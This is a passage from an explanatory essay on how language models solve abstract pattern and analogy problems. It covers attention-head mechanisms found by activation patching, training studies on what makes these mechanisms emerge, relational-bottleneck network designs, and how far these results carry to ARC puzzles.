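| To complete | kas bun ? |

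The answer is "kas", because under the ABA rule the third word repeats the first. Under the ABB rule, with examples such as "mip dax dax", the answer would be "bun". Yang and colleagues drew the tokens at random, so the model couldn't use associations between words to find the answer. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, got 95% right after two examples. Copying either of the last two words at random would get 50%.

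They propose that the model solves the problem in three steps:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* act at the third word of each example. The query of the second "mip" matches the key of the first "mip". The value that the head copies holds the first word's place in the example and leaves out the word itself. The second "mip" and the second "tov" therefore get the same label, A.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* act at the end of the text, where the answer is due. They copy the labels from the third word of each example, so the model now predicts another A.
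3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* use the label A to find the word with that role in the unfinished example, and copy "kas".

The last step works only if the model has already linked "kas" with A. Yang and colleagues assume it does this by adding the label to the numbers it keeps for "kas". Joffe and Eliasmith's vectors worked similarly, since a query for "the shorter one" returned whatever colour filled that role. If the proposal is right, the model is matching relations, because "mip", "tov" and "kas" correspond through their roles alone.

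### Activation patching

Yang and colleagues used *activation patching* to test whether the model's answer depends on the heads that seem to do these jobs. They ran the model on one text and saved the numbers that one head produced. They then ran it on another text, replaced that head's numbers with the saved ones, and measured how the model's output changed.

The test depends on choosing the right pair of texts.

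| Rule | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | mip dax mip, tov rel tov, kas bun | kas |
| ABB | dax mip mip, rel tov tov, bun kas | kas |

Both texts have the same answer, and their examples end in the same words. If an early head recorded only the last word of an example, moving its numbers from the ABB text to the ABA text would change nothing. If the head recorded the word's role, the model should treat the ABA text as ABB and favour "bun", which is wrong for both texts. To test the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues instead kept the rule the same and swapped the last two words.

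They measured the effect as

s = [L*(bun) − L*(kas)] − [L(bun) − L(kas)],

where L is the model's raw score for a word before patching and L* its score afterwards. An effect of 1 multiplies the odds of "bun" against "kas" by e, or about 2.7.

In Llama-3.1 70B, the largest effects of single heads were roughly 0.5 for abstraction, 1 for induction and 1.2 for retrieval. An effect of 0.5 raises the odds by about 65%, which often won't be enough to change the answer. But the model has 5,120 heads, so we wouldn't expect one of them to control the answer alone. Patching a whole layer at one position had effects of up to about 1.5 for roles and 5 for words. When Yang and colleagues switched off the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the heads with the smallest effects from the same layers, they had to switch off nearly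 all of them to do as much damage.

They tested 13 models from four families, ranging from 124 million to 72 billion weights. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had all three types of head and were nearly perfect after ten examples. The older GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no abstraction heads.

The same three stages appeared in letter-string problems and in analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. The heads that mattered for ABA patterns also tended to matter for letter strings, but much less so for the word analogies. The model therefore seems to contain several similar mechanisms, some specialised, rather than one general mechanism for analogy.

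The roles are also not perfectly abstract, because the output of the abstraction heads still contains some information about the particular word. Even so, a simple classifier trained on this output to tell ABA from ABB was more than 98% accurate on problems with entirely new words. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model probably only approximates the three steps.

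The word "symbol" may also be too strong. With only two rules, labelling the third word "A" has the same effect as labelling the whole example "ABA". A label for the whole example would still be relational, because it depends on which words match, but it would be cruder than a symbol the model could combine freely with others.

More examples seem to strengthen the mechanism, which is already present without them. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that the effect of individual attention heads grows up to eightfold between one example and ten. Patching in activations from runs with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% with one example in the prompt, and from 1% to 56% with none.

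### What makes the mechanism appear in training

Something in ordinary training must produce these heads, since nobody designed them. Li and Webb (2026) investigated this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems with one example each.

They averaged a network's activations at the third word over many ABA problems, and did the same for ABB. Then, on a new problem, they subtracted the average for its own rule from the activations and added the average for the other rule. The *flip rate* is the share of problems on which the network then gave the other rule's answer. This measure is stricter than Yang and colleagues' because it counts only answers that changed.

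| What varied | Least variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words tied to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The last row, where every word was tied to one role, is the most relevant to whether networks use relations or statistics. Half the words appeared in training only as A and half only as B, so a network could solve each problem by checking whether the example ended in an A word, without detecting that any word was repeated. Networks trained this way still scored almost perfectly on new problems of the same kind.

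Li and Webb then swapped the words' roles. Networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed if every word had been tied to a role, but networks with a much larger vocabulary still succeeded. The surface shortcut and the relational method had scored the same on the ordinary test, just as "copy the colour of the isolated cell" fits both demonstrations of the bar puzzle.

With small vocabularies, the solution also changed during training. The networks first reached high accuracy with a method that hardly responded to the swapped averages, and their flip rate rose sharply only after much more training.

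The design of the network mattered less than the data. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that might help it handle symbols, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or higher. A plain network without attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models (2025)* reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template.

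However, Li and Webb's transformers reproduced only the abstraction heads, not the symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They applied the rule by keeping the last two words in separate parts of the list and swapping them when the rule required it. Li and Webb suspect that a greater variety of rules would produce the missing heads, but they haven't tested this. Their results also provide little evidence about learning from few examples, because most of the networks trained on millions of problems.

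### Analogy as a map between two sets

ABA patterns involve only three words at a time. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, studied analogies between larger systems, in the way that the solar system is like an atom. They define an analogy as a one-to-one map F from one set of entities to another that preserves relations:

r(F(x), F(y)) = r(x, y).

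If a map F preserves structure and the planet revolves around the sun, then F(planet) must revolve around F(sun). This is essentially Gentner's parallel connectivity, with identical relations on both sides. Mathematicians call this general kind of map a functor.

Minegishi and colleagues trained a small transformer on invented facts about two sets of entities with the same relations. The facts included most of the pairs linking an entity to its counterpart in the other set, and the network had to work out the missing pairs. It first memorised the facts. It then learned to combine them, as when someone infers from "Alice is Bob's mother" and "Bob is Carol's father" that Alice is Carol's grandmother. It learned to find the missing counterparts by analogy last.

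Two changes inside the network accompanied this. The numbers representing the two sets came to form matching shapes, so that roughly the same step led from each entity to its counterpart. The token f, which asks for the counterpart, came to represent that step:

F(x) ≈ x + f.

Thoms and colleagues used the same kind of arithmetic for their vector analogies. It works better here because training can adjust the entities' positions until one vector offset fits every pair.

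The ability to make analogies was fragile. It never appeared with only 100 kinds of relation, probably because the network needs varied relations to tell the entities apart. With 1,000 kinds, some networks learned to make the analogy and later lost the ability. It also failed to appear when Minegishi and colleagues held out 90% of the pairs. A little weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, helped the network learn analogies sooner, but strong weight decay prevented it from learning them, though it could still combine facts. Networks that represented each token with 64 numbers almost never succeeded. Those that used 128 or 256 did better, but 512 made learning harder again. Deeper networks also did worse until the researchers adjusted the learning rate, so some of these failures may reflect the training settings more than any limit of the design.

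In the standard set-up, the network could have succeeded by elimination, because there are ten entities on each side and holding out a tenth of the pairs leaves only one to find. But elimination doesn't require any relations, so it can't easily explain why the network failed when there were too few kinds of relation.

Minegishi and colleagues then gave a similar problem to two Gemma-2 language models. In the later layers, the numbers representing matching entities moved closer together as the correct answer became more probable. They acknowledge that this evidence is mostly correlational. The main experiments also used two perfectly matched sets and a special token to request a counterpart, whereas Hofstadter remembered the Danish pier without either.

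In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) proved that a very simplified transformer can learn to transfer properties between similar things. Suppose it learns that two animals both have feathers, and that one of them is a bird. Training gives the two animals nearly the same internal representation, so the network labels the other one a bird as well. If it learns the facts in stages, it has to learn that both have feathers before it learns that one is a bird. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights broadly agreed with the theory. This explains how a network can generalise between things with similar attributes, but it doesn't show that the network aligns relations, as mapping the sun onto the nucleus requires.

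### Networks that pass on only relations

A designer can build relational processing into a network instead of relying on training to produce it. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) review such designs in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*. A *relational bottleneck* is any mechanism that passes only the relations between objects to the later parts of a network.

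A network called CoRelNet turns each object into a list of numbers, calculates how similar every pair of lists is, and puts the results in a table. If we write 1 for "same" and 0 for "different", "mip dax mip" becomes the rows 1 0 1, 0 1 0 and 1 0 1. "Tov rel tov" gives the same table, and so would three pictures of a dog, a cat and the same dog. The rest of the network receives only the table, so it can't learn a shortcut based on particular words or animals.

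The Abstractor applies the idea to attention. In an ordinary head, the query, key and value all come from the objects, so the head can copy details of an object to other places. In the Abstractor's heads, the queries and keys still come from the objects, but the values are separate learned lists that might stand only for "first place" or "second place". The objects determine which of these lists a head retrieves, but the head doesn't pass on the objects' own details. The symbol abstraction heads in language models do roughly the same thing, and Yang and colleagues got the idea of looking for them from this design.

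The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), an earlier design with a separate memory for roles, could learn relational patterns from as few as four examples, where standard networks need thousands. In one test, researchers trained networks on 5 of 100 objects, and only the ESBN handled the other 95 well. Networks with a similar memory but no bottleneck needed about ten times as much training data as the ESBN. When trained to sort objects, the Abstractor learned much faster than a transformer.

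Sorting matters for ARC because it depends on "greater than", which is not symmetric. A network that compares two objects by multiplying their lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products gets the same answer in either order. The Abstractor uses different calculations for the query and the key, so "x is longer than y" and "y is longer than x" can have different values. Designers can also feed the output of one bottleneck into another to represent relations between relations, which Gentner's systematicity requires.

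For ARC, however, the bottleneck removes information needed for the answer. A solver can't infer from one bar being longer that it should paint that bar colour 4, so the network needs another way to get the colour, such as the retrieval heads in a language model. The Abstractor can produce a sequence of outputs, unlike the original ESBN and CoRelNet. All three designs also need something to divide the input into objects first, which is a large part of the difficulty in ARC.

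Li and Webb's results suggest that a bottleneck makes relational learning more efficient but isn't essential for it. Their plain network had no bottleneck and still learned to respond to roles, after training on far more than four examples.

### When "next" is not one concept

Copycat has a single node for "successor", which it uses wherever one letter follows another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for something comparable in two Llama-3.1 models. If a model has an abstract concept, its internal representation of the concept should stay much the same when the language or format of the problem changes.

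They began with *function vectors*, which are sums of the outputs of selected attention heads. Adding the function vector for antonyms while a model reads "fast:" can make it answer "slow". But these vectors depended on the question's format. Vectors from multiple-choice questions about antonyms were more similar to vectors from multiple-choice questions about categories than to vectors from open questions about antonyms. This is a problem for the strongest reading of Yang and colleagues' results, because the symbolic induction heads they found were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (correlation 0.86). The roles those heads represent may be independent of the particular words but still depend on the format of the problem.

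Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs depended mainly on the concept, and added the outputs of the best three to make a *concept vector*. This worked fairly well for antonyms and categories. The vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Sometimes the vector represented the right concept when the model's answer was wrong, much as o3 could state the intended rule for a picture but draw the wrong grid.

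The method failed for "previous" and "next". Some problems used familiar lists, such as Monday → Tuesday, while others asked for the item after an asterisk in a row of letters or words. No head scored above 0.16 for these concepts, compared with 0.75 for the best head on the verbal concepts. The larger model still solved 98% of the list problems and 62% of the asterisk problems, but apparently without using one concept of "next" for both.

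The same model did badly on letter-string problems with a reordered alphabet. It solved 35% of the problems with the usual order, 10% with two letters moved, and none with ten or twenty moved. There were only 20 problems per alphabet, but the decline is similar to the one Lewis and Mitchell found in GPT-4.

Yang and colleagues had found heads that track roles in letter strings too. The two results are compatible if a model handles roles within each type of problem but has no shared representation of "next" that it can apply to a new type. It is also possible, as Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge, that they missed a shared representation because their method finds only fairly simple, linear ones.

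### The distance from ABA to ARC

The three steps that Yang and colleagues describe would suit the bar puzzle. A network could label each bar "longer" or "shorter", apply the pattern from the demonstrations, in which the longer bar takes the shorter bar's colour, and use the label "shorter" to retrieve colour 4. But none of these studies shows a network doing this. Mondorf and colleagues examined a model's internal processing as it read ConceptARC-100 tasks, but did not change anything in it to test what caused its answers.

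An ABA problem also lacks most of what makes ARC difficult. The words are already separate tokens, the only relation is sameness, and the answer is a single word from the text. In the bar puzzle, the network has to group cells into bars and compare their lengths. ARC-AGI-2 tasks combine several rules, and the answer can have hundreds of cells. A mechanism slightly affected by surface details may still choose correctly between "kas" and "bun", but small errors matter more in ARC, where one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

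The models Yang and colleagues examined are also much weaker than those with the best ARC scores. I think it's plausible that a reasoning model could solve a harder puzzle by repeating simple matches like these over many written steps, but the experiments only tested prediction of the next word.

### Relations learned from statistics

*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning (2024)* raises the question of whether the ability to make analogies could be a by-product of general statistical learning. For ABA patterns, it appears to be. The claim that an intelligent machine needs a purpose-built analogy program assumes that no system will match relations unless its designers program it to, and this result undermines that assumption. The result doesn't show that people acquire the ability in the same way, and the paper says that language models are not a plausible account of how it develops in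 humans.

Yang and colleagues go further and suggest that neural networks can acquire abstract reasoning only by developing their own form of symbol processing. Their experiments show that certain models use these heads for certain problems, but not that symbol processing is the only way to reason abstractly. Li and Webb's plain network, whose inner workings nobody has yet explained, may work quite differently.

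Statistical training can produce relational processing, so relations and statistics are not alternatives if "statistics" refers to how a network gets its weights. A network that responds to roles still differs from one that responds to surface regularities. Li and Webb produced both kinds by changing the training data, and the ordinary test scores didn't distinguish them. A single network may also respond to roles for some features and to surface regularities for others. For example, an ARC solver might ignore colour when it matches bars but depend on their particular lengths.
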